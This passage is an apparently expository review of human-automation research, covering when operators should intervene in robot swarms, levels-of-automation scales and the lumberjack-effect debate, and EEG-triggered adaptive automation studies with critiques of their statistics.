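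It supports only part of the idea. Operators searching for targets found significantly fewer with the delay (p = .021), although they were also working from information that was ten seconds old. The prediction display removed most of that handicap. People who had it gave about a third fewer commands than people without a delay and found about as many targets (p = .467). So the extra commands seem to have achieved little, but there is no sign that giving fewer helped people find more targets, which looks more like the plateau described earlier than the peak.

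Besides setting a heading, operators in the experiment could switch on a rule that pulled distant robots together and pushed crowded ones apart. Operators who used the rule after most heading commands kept their swarms better connected and covered more ground, but their swarms strayed further from the intended direction than those of operators who rarely used it. The two groups found similar numbers of targets, so no single pattern of intervention was best, even for one task with one swarm.

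A later experiment by Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), reported in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, asked people to divert a swarm from one formation to another and compared their timing with the calculated optimum. People learned to approximate the optimum, and displays showing the robots' progress towards agreement helped them. Sycara suggests that progress is hard to see unaided because people recognise a group by its common movement, and robots changing formation do not move in a common direction.

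The remaining errors were mostly commands given too early. Li, Nam and colleagues report in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* that people in such tasks almost always acted before the optimal time. This could be impatience, or it could be a reasonable response to uncertainty if, as in the one-robot example, a late command can be much worse than an early one.

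Nagavalli and colleagues proposed in 2014 that software could calculate the best moment for the operator to give a command. Li and colleagues tested a related aid with 21 people, who planned routes for ten robots by listing behaviours (flock east, gather, spread out) and how long each should last. Eleven of them had the option of entering only the durations and letting a program find the best order of behaviours. They did no better overall than the other ten in path length (p = .437) or completion time (p = .615), and used the program for only about a quarter of their plans. It could take eight seconds to respond, and its routes sometimes ended behind an obvious obstacle. Frequent users produced shorter paths, but they had chosen to use it often and may have been better at the task anyway. The program also left the timing to the human, which is the part that people get wrong, so the experiment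 provides little evidence about whether a timing aid would work.

People also intervene too early with single robots. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Each person could send it one waypoint per tunnel, after which it continued alone. Novices intervened significantly earlier than the others. Experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover by itself, though one of them still thought afterwards that waiting longer might have made the intervention unnecessary. The robot covered more ground with help from experienced or intermediate operators than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference (p = .13). In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better without help.

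The experienced operators also placed their waypoints better, pointing the robot away from the obstacle, so patience may not explain their better results. Only five operators were experienced. Because the rules allowed one intervention per tunnel, a novice who used the waypoint on a minor hesitation had none left when the robot got stuck. Acting early would probably do less harm in a mission with unlimited commands. The novices were about as confident in their interventions as the experienced operators (7.0 against 6.8 out of 10, among the 19 people whose ratings were complete), which suggests that a system cannot rely on inexperienced people to hold back.

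### A honeybee-like swarm with weak and strong human influence

A well-timed command can still do harm if it overrides too much of what the robots have worked out themselves. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) tested how much influence an operator should have over what the robots do.

The simulated swarm had to choose the best of several sites by a process modelled on how honeybees choose a nest. Robots leave a hub and wander until they find a site, then return and advertise it with a simulated dance. Other robots go to assess the advertised sites. When enough of them are assessing the same site, they begin to signal for it at the hub, and the signal spreads. Once every robot at the hub is signalling, the swarm commits to that site.

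A robot turns back at the first site it finds, so poor sites near the hub can keep the swarm from finding better ones behind them. In one layout, adding such sites reduced the swarm's success from 95% to 55%. The operator can see this problem on a map and help by placing beacons, which draw robots out of the hub towards a chosen spot and make them ignore sites elsewhere.

In simulations, strong beacons also let a stubborn operator with false information push the swarm to any site, however bad. When traps surrounded the best site, an operator who kept sending robots there with a strong beacon lost at least 80% of them. With a weaker beacon, which attracted only robots already exploring nearby, the loss was at most 21%.

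Ashcraft and colleagues therefore wrote a moderator, a program that adjusts the operator's influence during the mission. It lets one to five robots leave toward a beacon, depending on the beacon's distance, and releases no more until those return. If a beacon points into a trap, the robots do not come back, so the operator cannot send others after them.

The main experiment had 36 participants, who each supervised 100 robots in three runs of up to 16 minutes, for 108 runs in total. A third of the participants could place eight beacons at once (high influence), a third could place one (low influence), and a third could place one under the moderator's control. In one run the map showed every site correctly, in another it omitted some sites but always showed the best one, and in the third it marked the wrong quality for most or all sites. The table gives the number of runs in which the swarm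 chose the best site.

| Influence | Correct map | Best site missing | Sites mislabelled | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 69% |
| Low | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 61% |
| Moderated | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 50% |

Without an operator, the swarm succeeded in 34% of 300 simulated runs. With an operator, it did better overall at every level of human influence. But the researchers had designed the environments to be hard for the swarm and to contain patterns that a person could recognise, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much operators help swarms in general.

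Influence alone had no significant effect (p = .29), but its interaction with the quality of the map did (p = .024). The best amount of influence seems to have depended on what the operator knew, with low influence doing better when the map was right and high influence doing better when it was wrong. However, each combination of influence and map quality had only 12 runs. The paper lists eight of the 36 pairwise differences it tested as significant, and these do not include the two most striking contrasts, 11 against 6 with a correct map and 11 against 7 with a mislabelled one.

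Having eight beacons helped misinformed participants because they used them to explore. They sent robots to several sites, compared the reports with the map and found out where it was wrong. A participant with one beacon could check much less. When the map was correct, this exploration got in the way, because an operator who keeps placing beacons can prevent the robots at the hub from ever agreeing. Four of the 12 high-influence runs with a correct map ended without a decision, compared with none of the low-influence ones.

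### Why the moderator failed with people

Before the experiment, Ashcraft and colleagues tested the moderator with two programs standing in for the operator. The stubborn program placed beacons on whichever site the map showed as best and never changed its choice. The flexible program updated its assessment when robots reported back. The moderator clearly raised the share of runs in which the swarm chose the best site with both programs, but with human operators it gave the worst result of the three settings.

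| Operator | High influence | Low influence | Moderated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn program | 33% | 34% | 52% |
| Flexible program | 46% | 42% | 63% |
| People | 69% | 61% | 50% |

The moderator protects a swarm from bad commands, and the programs gave many of them. With mislabelled sites and high influence, the stubborn program succeeded in 0 of 30 runs and the flexible one in 10 of 30, while people succeeded in 11 of 12. People needed much less protection, so restricting them mostly blocked useful commands. They were also fairly restrained on their own, placing about 20 beacons a minute with high influence when they could have placed 67.

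A swarm sometimes gets stuck, divided evenly between two sites of similar quality. Somebody then has to push it firmly towards one site, but the moderator released too few robots at a time to do that. Six of the 36 moderated runs ended without a decision, compared with one of the 36 low-influence runs. The moderator is in effect a machine that checks the human, so the break-even calculation applies with the roles reversed. Its designers estimated the human error rate from simulated people.

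### The proposed curve of influence against performance

Ashcraft and colleagues illustrate their theory with a conceptual curve on which performance rises with the operator's influence, reaches a "sweet spot" and then falls. If the curve were a measurement, it would be the clearest interior optimum in swarm research. They say the sweet spot's position depends on the swarm, the environment and the operator.

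Their data fit the curve in only one of the three information conditions. With a correct map, success went from 34% with no operator to 92% with low influence and 50% with high influence. With mislabelled sites, it rose from 34% to 58% to 92%. With the best site missing, low influence made no difference and high influence raised success to 67%. Averaged over the three conditions, success rose with each increase in influence. The paper also has no scale for influence, only an order from less to more. It is not obvious where the moderated setting belongs in that order, since it limits the operator more in some situations than in others.

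The experiment also did not test full human control. Even at high influence, the robots made the final decision, and participants spent much of their time trying to influence the swarm's choice. Ashcraft and colleagues think letting the operator make the final choice would have saved a lot of time and hardly changed the sites chosen. With a correct map, an operator who could pick the site directly might be right nearly every time. If so, performance would fall at high influence and rise again at full control.

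The stubborn program's results suggest the same. With high influence and a correct map, it succeeded in 30 of 30 runs because it put every beacon on the right site and did nothing more. People with the same eight beacons and map succeeded in half of their runs. The fall on the right-hand side of the curve therefore seems to come from how people used their influence rather than how much they had. Training, or a map that people had reason to trust, might remove it.

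### Later experiments with herding and hazards

Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, studied swarms that take no commands, such as flocks of birds near an airport. A person can influence such a swarm only through something it avoids, as a shepherd moves sheep with a dog. In virtual reality, 24 people had 90 seconds to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen using a robot helper. In one condition, they steered the helper continuously with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons to make it circle the flock to the left or right, drive the flock forward, or stop, and the helper computed its own path around the edge of the flock.

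People penned about 20 of the 25 animals with the buttons, compared with 10 with the joystick (p < .001). They also rated their workload lower with the buttons (9.7 compared with 11.9 on a 21-point scale). The advantage did not differ significantly between tight and loose flocks (p = .133), although Yadav and colleagues had expected the buttons to help more with the loose flocks, which were harder.

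This is good evidence that constant control was too much for this task. But part of the gain must come from the skill built into the buttons, which kept the helper outside the flock, and behind it when driving. People with a joystick had to do that by hand, so a joystick with some automatic steering might have closed much of the gap. Ten of the 24 participants preferred the joystick anyway, and 14 wanted a mixture of the two, which nobody tested, so that they could take over when the flock split or the helper circled too tightly. The flock was also always the same size, and the number of robots can affect how hard the operator has to work, which is the subject of *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026).

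Other recent papers treat a balance between human and swarm control as a design principle but do not measure where that balance lies. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, argue that full human control would turn a swarm into an ordinary group of robots. In their experiment, 31 people used a tablet to mark hazards that the swarm's 20 robots could not detect, and to push robots briefly by swiping. More than half of the robots survived in nearly 94% of the tasks. Every participant had the same controls and the paper reports no runs without a person, so this figure cannot show whether more or less human influence would have saved more robots. *A new paradigm for marine ecological monitoring through swarm intelligence* proposes letting the operator set how strongly to bias a swarm of underwater robots towards a region. This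 would at least allow an experimenter to vary human influence in steps.

In *Should we get involved?*, Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025) built a simulation framework for comparing the roles a person might play in a robot team before the team is deployed. Such simulations may mislead, since in the honeybee study simulated operators ranked the moderator first and real operators ranked it last. For the herding task, the most useful addition would be a condition in which the helper decides for itself when to circle and when to drive. Without it, it is unclear whether the people pressing the buttons improved on what the helper could have done alone.

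## Levels of automation in simulated control tasks

The buttons in the herding task divided the work between person and machine. Researchers have ranked divisions like this since the 1970s and compared them in simulators, shifting one part of a job at a time from the operator to the computer. In several of these experiments, researchers also made the automation fail deliberately, which makes it possible to measure the contrast Bainbridge described between normal operation and breakdowns.

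### Scales for dividing the work

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea machines at MIT, proposed a ten-level scale of automation. A common version runs roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
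| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

Going from level 2 to level 3 only shortens a list, but going from level 5 to level 6 moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop. A system can also be at several levels at once. The MIT vehicle planner, for example, was at level 5 for new task lists and much higher for steering the vehicles.

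In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital system, for example, might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the infusion pump. Designers could automate each stage to a different level.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, used a similar division into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The levels in their taxonomy differ in how these functions are divided between the person and the computer. In "batch processing", for example, the person generates and selects the options and the computer carries them out.

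### Normal running and recovery from a failure

Endsley and Kaber tested their levels of automation on 30 people doing a control task in which the situation kept changing. The automation failed several times, so the experiment could compare normal operation with recovery from failures.

While the automation worked, people gained most from having the computer implement their decisions. But when the automation failed, people who had no part in implementation recovered worse.

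Automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. When the person and the computer generated options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone, so the intermediate arrangement did worst. Perhaps people needed extra time to go through the computer's list as well as think up their own options. The collaborative level also gave the worst performance in a simulated air-strike mission with four levels of decision support. The highest level did best on several measures, but it also led to more strikes on friendly targets.

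In Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people did a control task while also monitoring gauges. The experiment compared five levels of automation, from batch processing to full automation, and varied how much of the session the automation ran. Batch processing gave the best overall performance, so automating more than implementation did not help on average. However, the best level depended on how long the automation ran, because batch processing was not the best when the automation ran all the time, the schedule that otherwise worked best.

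### The lumberjack effect

Single experiments of this size can easily mislead. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe their group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It tested the prediction that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

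The meta-analysis ranked the conditions of each experiment by degree of automation. A design counted as more automated if it had a higher level within a stage or also covered later stages. The meta-analysis then compared this ranking with the ranking of the results using Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. Conditions whose results did not differ significantly received tied ranks.

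| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in normal running | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

The evidence is strongest for better routine performance. Workload ratings fell with automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relation in four. Of the nine experiments that measured both routine performance and recovery, eight had a more favourable correlation for routine performance, and the ninth showed no effect on either. Because the method uses ranks, these figures describe how consistently performance changed, not by how much.

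Recovery seems to suffer most when automation moves from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that covered this change, automation's correlation with routine performance was +0.68 and its correlation with recovery was −0.90. People who still have to choose the action must keep track of the situation, which could explain why they are better prepared when the automation stops. However, the −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. Members of the group that wrote the meta-analysis ran both, which makes the result less solid still.

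It also fits poorly with Endsley and Kaber's experiment, in which people recovered less well when implementation was automated but had better situation awareness when selection was automated. When the meta-analysis ranked the levels in that experiment from low to high, their correlation with recovery was nearly zero (0.03). In that task, which function was automated mattered more than the overall level of automation.

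### Why the best level depends on failures

In the meta-analysis, each step up in automation tended to improve performance in normal running and worsen recovery from failures. There was no level below which more automation helped without also making recovery worse. An earlier experiment had suggested instead that medium levels are best because they keep the operator involved. To choose a level, a designer has to know how often the automation fails and how serious the failures are.

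The following numbers are invented. Suppose a control room loses some minutes of production in every shift, and many more in a shift when the automation fails. With low automation it loses 10 minutes in a normal shift and 100 in a shift with a failure. With medium automation it loses 6 and 200, and with high automation 3 and 500. If a fraction q of shifts has a failure, the average loss is

(1 − q) × normal loss + q × failure loss.

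| Shifts with a failure | Low automation | Medium automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **14.5** | 15.7 | 27.9 |
| 2% | 11.8 | **9.9** | 12.9 |
| 0.5% | 10.5 | 7.0 | **5.5** |
| 0.5%, each failure ten times as costly | **15.0** | 16.0 | 28.0 |

Each level is best in at least one row, although the operators and their skills are the same throughout. Medium automation is best only if between about 1% and 3.8% of shifts have a failure. If a failure under medium automation took up 350 minutes instead of 200, medium automation would never be best. Low automation would be better above about 1.7%, and high automation below that. In practice, a sharp loss at one boundary, such as the step to automated choice of action, could have this effect by making medium automation almost as fragile as high automation.

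The calculation assumes that making the automation more reliable does not affect the operator. In *From Here to Autonomy*, which covers four decades of research, Endsley (2017) argues that it does. She uses the term "automation conundrum" for the problem that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less aware its operators will be and the less able to take over. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, lists the causes given in her paper. Operators become complacent when nothing goes wrong, trust the automation too much and get bored, and these problems grow as the automation improves.

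In the example, suppose engineers cut the failure rate from 2% to 0.5%, but operators of the highly automated version lose so much practice that a failure now causes a loss of 1,000 minutes instead of 500. The average loss is then 8.0 minutes with high automation and 7.0 with medium automation, assuming the medium version's operators stay as capable as before. Medium automation therefore remains the better choice, even though failures are four times rarer. Despite the conundrum, better automation still reduces the average loss with high automation from 12.9 to 8.0 minutes. But a designer who ignores the operators' decline will overestimate the gain.

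Endsley's remedies include using automation only where necessary and making it very obvious when control passes to the person. Both would reduce the formula's value for the harm from a failure, so they could change which level is best without making the machine more reliable.

### Professional operators in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students who had trained for a few hours at most. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the results apply to professionals in complex workplaces. They took the four experiments with non-student participants and added one of their own. More automation clearly improved routine performance in only one of the five, which tested airline pilots. It made no difference in three and worsened performance in the other.

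This is a fair objection to using the meta-analysis as a design rule for power stations. It is weaker evidence that power stations don't have the trade-off, because only one of the five experiments, the one with air traffic controllers, measured how well people performed after the automation failed.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the lumberjack effect more directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, with help from a computerised system that had one manual version and three increasingly automated ones. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

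Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. In the simulator, a plant valve failed to close, but the procedure system kept working. One would expect a good support system to help with a plant fault, so the result is little evidence of what happens when the support system itself gives bad advice or none. They also objected that the measure of situation awareness asked operators which plant parameters were important, because an operator could know this without knowing the plant's current state, such as whether a valve was open.

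The experiment had eight crews per condition, which may be too few to detect a difference, and it did not measure routine performance. In their ratings, the crews also reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased, which points towards the lumberjack effect. In their rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their conclusion. They suspect that the effect is trivially small outside the laboratory. In 2024 they argued for broadening the idea of automation failure to include cases where a faulty sensor gives bad data to automation that is otherwise working as designed, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

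The most serious objection is about what failed. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when people lose the automation, and the crews never lost it, so the effect is untested in this setting rather than refuted. A better test would also have to make failures rare. Experiments typically include several failures in one session, and people often miss the first but detect later ones more easily. A professional may only ever face a first failure, so averaging over several could understate the danger.

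### The dispute over a single scale

All these comparisons assume that designs can be ranked from less to more automated. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Sheridan's scale makes every increase in automation look like a loss of human control. He proposes rating automation and human control separately, so that a design can be high on both. For instance, a surgical robot is highly automated but lets the surgeon make finer incisions than she could by hand. An airbag is high on automation and low on control because a person has no time to intervene, while a piano is low on automation and high on control.

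Shneiderman also accepts that a system can have too much automation or too much human control. The 737 MAX had an automatic system that the manual did not mention and that pilots were not trained to override. To limit excessive human control, aircraft have interlocks that stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust before the plane is on the ground. His claim that combining high automation with high human control improves performance rests on such examples, not on an experiment that varied the two separately.

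*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) divides autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. Engineers did not let them fully use their capabilities because a mistake would have had such serious consequences. Giving a machine more freedom than it has the competence to handle is over-trust. A single level of automation does not distinguish these two mismatches, although the first calls for less intervention and the second for more.

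Bradshaw and colleagues also cite a US Defense Science Board task force that advised the Pentagon to stop debating levels of autonomy. A mission consists of many functions that change over time and run in parallel, and each may need its own division of work between people and machines. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) quote a US aviation report on several airlines that trained pilots with a strict hierarchy of levels, then dropped it after finding that pilots combine autopilot, autothrottle and other features in ways that have no simple order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful.

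Levels of automation still have defenders. David Kaber, Endsley's co-author, opened a 2018 special issue on the subject, which EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber concedes that the predictions are often imprecise but finds levels useful and sees no replacement ready. He also points out that the car industry has adopted its own scale. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the lack of an alternative does not justify relying on a model that predicts badly. Sheridan partly agrees with the critics. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as saying that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", and that the US road safety agency's categories for automated cars are a poor use of them.

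Much of this dispute is about which systems the scale can compare. It can rank two versions of a system that differ in one function, such as who implements the decision, because one version plainly has more automation. It gives no clear ranking if one version automates the diagnosis completely and the other automates part of the treatment. The 2014 meta-analysis had no way to rank such a pair either, and none of its 18 experiments included one.

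A second dimension does not remove the trade-off between routine performance and recovery either. A surgeon operating a robot acts all the time and stays in practice. A pilot with an excellent override switch may have just as much control over the aircraft but use it once a year. Both would count as having high control, yet the pilot is far more exposed to Endsley's conundrum.

### How people respond when reliability changes

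If the best level depends on how often the automation fails, operators might benefit from changing level as they learn how reliable it is. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Oklahoma State University asked 45 people which level they would choose. The participants completed five six-minute scenarios in random order, one at each level from manual to fully automatic. In each scenario, they kept a moving marker on target while monitoring a system, answering calls and managing pumps. Only the automation of the tracking task could fail. It was 50%, 70% or 99% reliable depending on the group, and participants didn't know which group they were in.

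After each scenario, participants said which level of automation they would have switched to if given the choice. When the system kept failing, they consistently wanted a lower one. Experience alone led them in the same direction as the calculation above. But they never changed the level, so the experiment does not show whether moving down would have improved their results.

Tracking improved with both reliability and level of automation, and the benefit of a higher level did not differ detectably between the three reliability groups (p = .905). People in the 50% group who wanted more manual control might therefore have done worse at the task if they had been given it. They may still have had good reasons for wanting it, such as staying ready for the next failure, which a six-minute score would not capture.

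Situation awareness also rose with the level of automation, as it had among the nuclear crews but contrary to the trend in the meta-analysis. At least part of the rise is due to how situation awareness was measured. Participants rated their understanding, the attention they had to spare and the attention the task demanded, and the score was the sum of the first two ratings minus the third. Automation that makes a task less demanding therefore raises the score even if people know no more about the situation. An on-screen indicator also showed whenever the automation failed, so participants did not have to detect failures themselves, which is the part of monitoring that people find hardest.

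## Matching automation to the operator's mental state

The best level of automation depends on how often the machine fails and on the operator's mental state, which can change within minutes. In the worked example at the start, fewer decisions were worth checking when the reviewer was tired than when alert. A system that could detect this difference could send the reviewer fewer decisions when tired and more when alert. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to build such systems using sensors that record signals from the operator's brain, heart or eyes.

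### How mental states change an operator's behaviour

Too much work can affect people in different ways. An operator concentrating hard on one task may fail to see a warning light or hear an alarm despite having normal sight and hearing, which psychologists call inattentional blindness or deafness. If the demands rise so far that success looks impossible, people may stop trying. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* (Dehais, Lafont and colleagues, 2020) calls this effort withdrawal and illustrates it with a memory test in which people compare each item in a sequence with the one a set number of steps earlier. When the gap reached seven steps, performance fell, and so did activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, which plans and controls behaviour.

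Too little work also causes trouble, because people's minds wander when they watch a display on which almost nothing happens. Fatigue can look much the same to an observer, but it feels different to the operator. Pütz, Mertens and colleagues (2024), in *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance*, distinguish the effort people put into a task from the effort they feel. During a long session, people often put in less effort while feeling that they are putting in more, so a tired operator may honestly report working hard while paying less attention.

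Stress pushes people towards habits. Dehais and colleagues describe aircrews who try to land at all costs in bad weather, and people in a fire who keep pushing a door that they need to pull. This is perseveration, which means continuing an action after it has stopped serving the goal. Lack of ability or effort does not explain the mistake, because the crews are usually capable of acting correctly and tend to try harder as the goal becomes harder to reach. Dehais and colleagues suggest that high levels of the brain chemicals dopamine and noradrenaline suppress the prefrontal cortex and leave deeper regions to produce well-learned responses. Those responses are fast but suit only simple, familiar situations.

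### The inverted U

Much of the work on adaptive automation assumes that people perform best at a medium level of workload or arousal (the body's readiness to respond) and worse at higher or lower levels. Researchers usually trace the idea to Yerkes and Dodson, who reported in 1908 that mice learned a difficult discrimination fastest with electric shocks of medium strength. If the idea holds for operators, automation should take over work when the operator is busy and return it when the operator is idle. The best degree of human intervention would then lie between the extremes and change from minute to minute.

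Some of the support for the curve comes from neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which fire less when they receive too little or too much dopamine or noradrenaline. Evidence from control tasks is patchier. Hart's four-hour missions at MIT could not confirm the curve. *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction* (Chanel, Roy and colleagues, 2020) cites a multi-robot experiment with three levels of automation, in which a moderate level improved performance and higher levels made people disengage. That fits the curve, but the researchers set the level of automation, not the workload itself. The curve is also hard to refute, because almost any result fits if researchers can decide afterwards where the middle was.

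Dehais and colleagues mainly criticize a related idea, that tasks use up a single limited stock of mental resources. They keep the inverted U for brain chemistry. But they place the harmful states on two dimensions, arousal and task engagement, which shows why a single curve is a poor guide for a designer. A bored operator and one who has given up are both disengaged, but the first has low arousal and the second has high arousal, so they probably need opposite treatment.

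| State | Engagement | What the operator does | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind wandering | Low, with low arousal | Thinks about something else | Make the task more challenging, or add a second one |
| Effort withdrawal | Low, with high arousal | Gives up | Make the task achievable again |
| Perseveration | High | Continues with a failing plan | Briefly remove the information that holds their attention |
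| Inattentional blindness or deafness | High | Misses an alarm | Show a more conspicuous signal, such as pulsing yellow chevrons |

Several of these remedies have some experimental support. For example, removing a piece of information from the display for about a fifth of a second helped people abandon a plan that no longer made sense. This is unrelated to raising or lowering their workload. A system that measured only engagement might even rate a pilot who stubbornly pursued a hopeless landing as in excellent condition.

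### From sensor to switch

A closed-loop system measures the operator's state, changes the task in response and then measures the state again. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome described an early example in 1995, and NASA's Langley Research Center funded later work on it. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues used the version described below in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*.

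1. Electrodes at four places on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) 200 times a second.
2. Software discards stretches of signal with abnormally high voltages, which usually come from something other than the brain.
3. It measures the power of the signal in three frequency bands: theta (4–8 Hz), alpha (8–13 Hz) and beta (13–22 Hz).
4. Every two seconds it computes an engagement index for the last 20 seconds, equal to 20 × beta / (alpha + theta).
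5. It compares the index with the person's own average from a practice session. If the index is higher, the computer takes over one of the tasks. If it is lower, the person gets the task back.

Suppose a person's average index is 8. If beta makes up 20% of the power in the three bands, the index is 20 × 20/80 = 5, and the person has to do the task by hand. If beta rises to 40%, the index is 13.3 and the computer takes over. The original system responded only to whether the index was rising or falling, so it could take a task away from someone whose engagement had risen slightly but was still very low. Comparing the index with a personal average was meant to prevent this.

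Newer systems often replace the fixed formula with a classifier, a program that learns from examples what a person's signals look like during easy and hard work. Neither method determines how the system should respond to the state it detects. The rule in step 5 gives work back to the operator whenever engagement is low, which is sensible if the operator is daydreaming but would make matters worse if they have given up under overload.

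### Brain-wave experiments with yoked controls

Switching a task back and forth can help by itself, so an experiment needs a control group to show that the operator's state matters. In a 1995 study by Scallen, Hancock and Duley, which didn't measure brain activity, six pilots kept a marker on target better when the automation switched every 15 seconds than when it switched every 30 or 60. To control for this effect, researchers "yoke" some participants to others. A yoked participant gets the same switches at the same moments as a partner whose brain signals control the system, so the switches don't depend on the yoked participant's own state.

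In *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, Prinzel (1998) divided 36 people into three groups. Everyone tried to keep a marker on target while counting high-pitched tones, and a computer took over the tracking at times. In the first group, each person's brain signals controlled the switching. The second, yoked group received the same pattern of switches as the first, and the third group received random switches. Average tracking error was 8.55 in the brain-controlled group, 11.06 in the yoked group and 10.45 in the random group.

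Everyone did the tasks under both the rule described above and a reversed rule, which gave the tracking task to people who were already highly engaged. The brain-controlled group under the normal rule tracked better than any other combination of group and rule. Under that rule, it also counted about 94% of the tones correctly, compared with 87% for the yoked group and 85% for the random group.

This is the best evidence in the brain-wave studies that the timing of help matters, but it is not overwhelming. Each group had only 12 people, and the overall difference between the groups was barely significant (F = 3.31, against a threshold of about 3.28). The brain-controlled group also reported less workload, with an average rating of 63.7 compared with about 88 for each of the other groups. But Prinzel's text also gives this group averages of 72.5 and 87.7 under the two rules, which cannot average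 to 63.7. Those figures match the average across all three groups, so Prinzel probably mislabelled them.

Bailey and colleagues ran a similar comparison in which participants did the tracking task while also managing fuel tanks, watching gauges for failures and trying to remember the readings on other instruments. Among the 36 people whose data they analysed, brain-controlled switching made no significant difference to tracking, fuel management, monitoring or workload. Tracking error was slightly higher with brain-controlled switching than in the yoked group (29.8 compared with 28.1).

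The paper does report that brain control improved situation awareness for people who had scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation. The evidence for this is weak. Complacent people with yoked switches remembered fewer readings than less complacent people in either group, but follow-up tests found no significant difference between complacent people with and without brain control.

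Chance could explain why the two experiments disagree. The extra tasks may also have diluted the effect, since the system could take over only the tracking task. Bailey and colleagues point out that some earlier successes with this system came from comparing the normal rule with the reversed one. That comparison can make the normal rule look good merely because the reversed one is harmful.

### Air traffic controllers with a changing display

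In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) used a more realistic task. Twelve students near the end of their training at France's civil aviation school handled simulated air traffic in two 15-minute scenarios, each of which started easy and became hard. In one scenario, signs of high workload in the EEG triggered four changes to the display. The display showed only critical alerts, hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio and made collision warnings more conspicuous. The students still made every decision about where aircraft should go.

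The help came on more often in the hard part than in the easy part (p = 0.04), so the classifier was detecting something relevant. Controllers also responded faster in the scenario with help (p = 0.045). They rated their workload lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

The experiment compared EEG-triggered help only with no help. Hiding irrelevant aircraft might be just as useful if done all the time or at random. Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent help could leave controllers with too little to do, but they did not test this. The result therefore shows that this package of help was useful, but not whether the brain measurements contributed anything.

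On the short calibration tasks, the classifier distinguished easy from hard work with an average accuracy of 75%. At that accuracy, most alarms would be false if overload is rare. Suppose a controller is overloaded 10% of the time and the classifier is right 75% of the time in both states. In 100 periods, it detects 7.5 of the 10 overloaded ones and raises false alarms in 22.5 of the other 90. Three quarters of the help would come when the controller does not need it. This hardly matters if the help only tidies the screen, but it could matter a great deal if it transfers control of a vehicle.

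The loop is also too slow for an emergency that unfolds within seconds. Aricò and colleagues averaged the workload index over 30 seconds to stop the display from changing too often. After a sudden jump in workload, an average like this takes about 15 seconds to move halfway to the new level.

### Help triggered by performance or by the task

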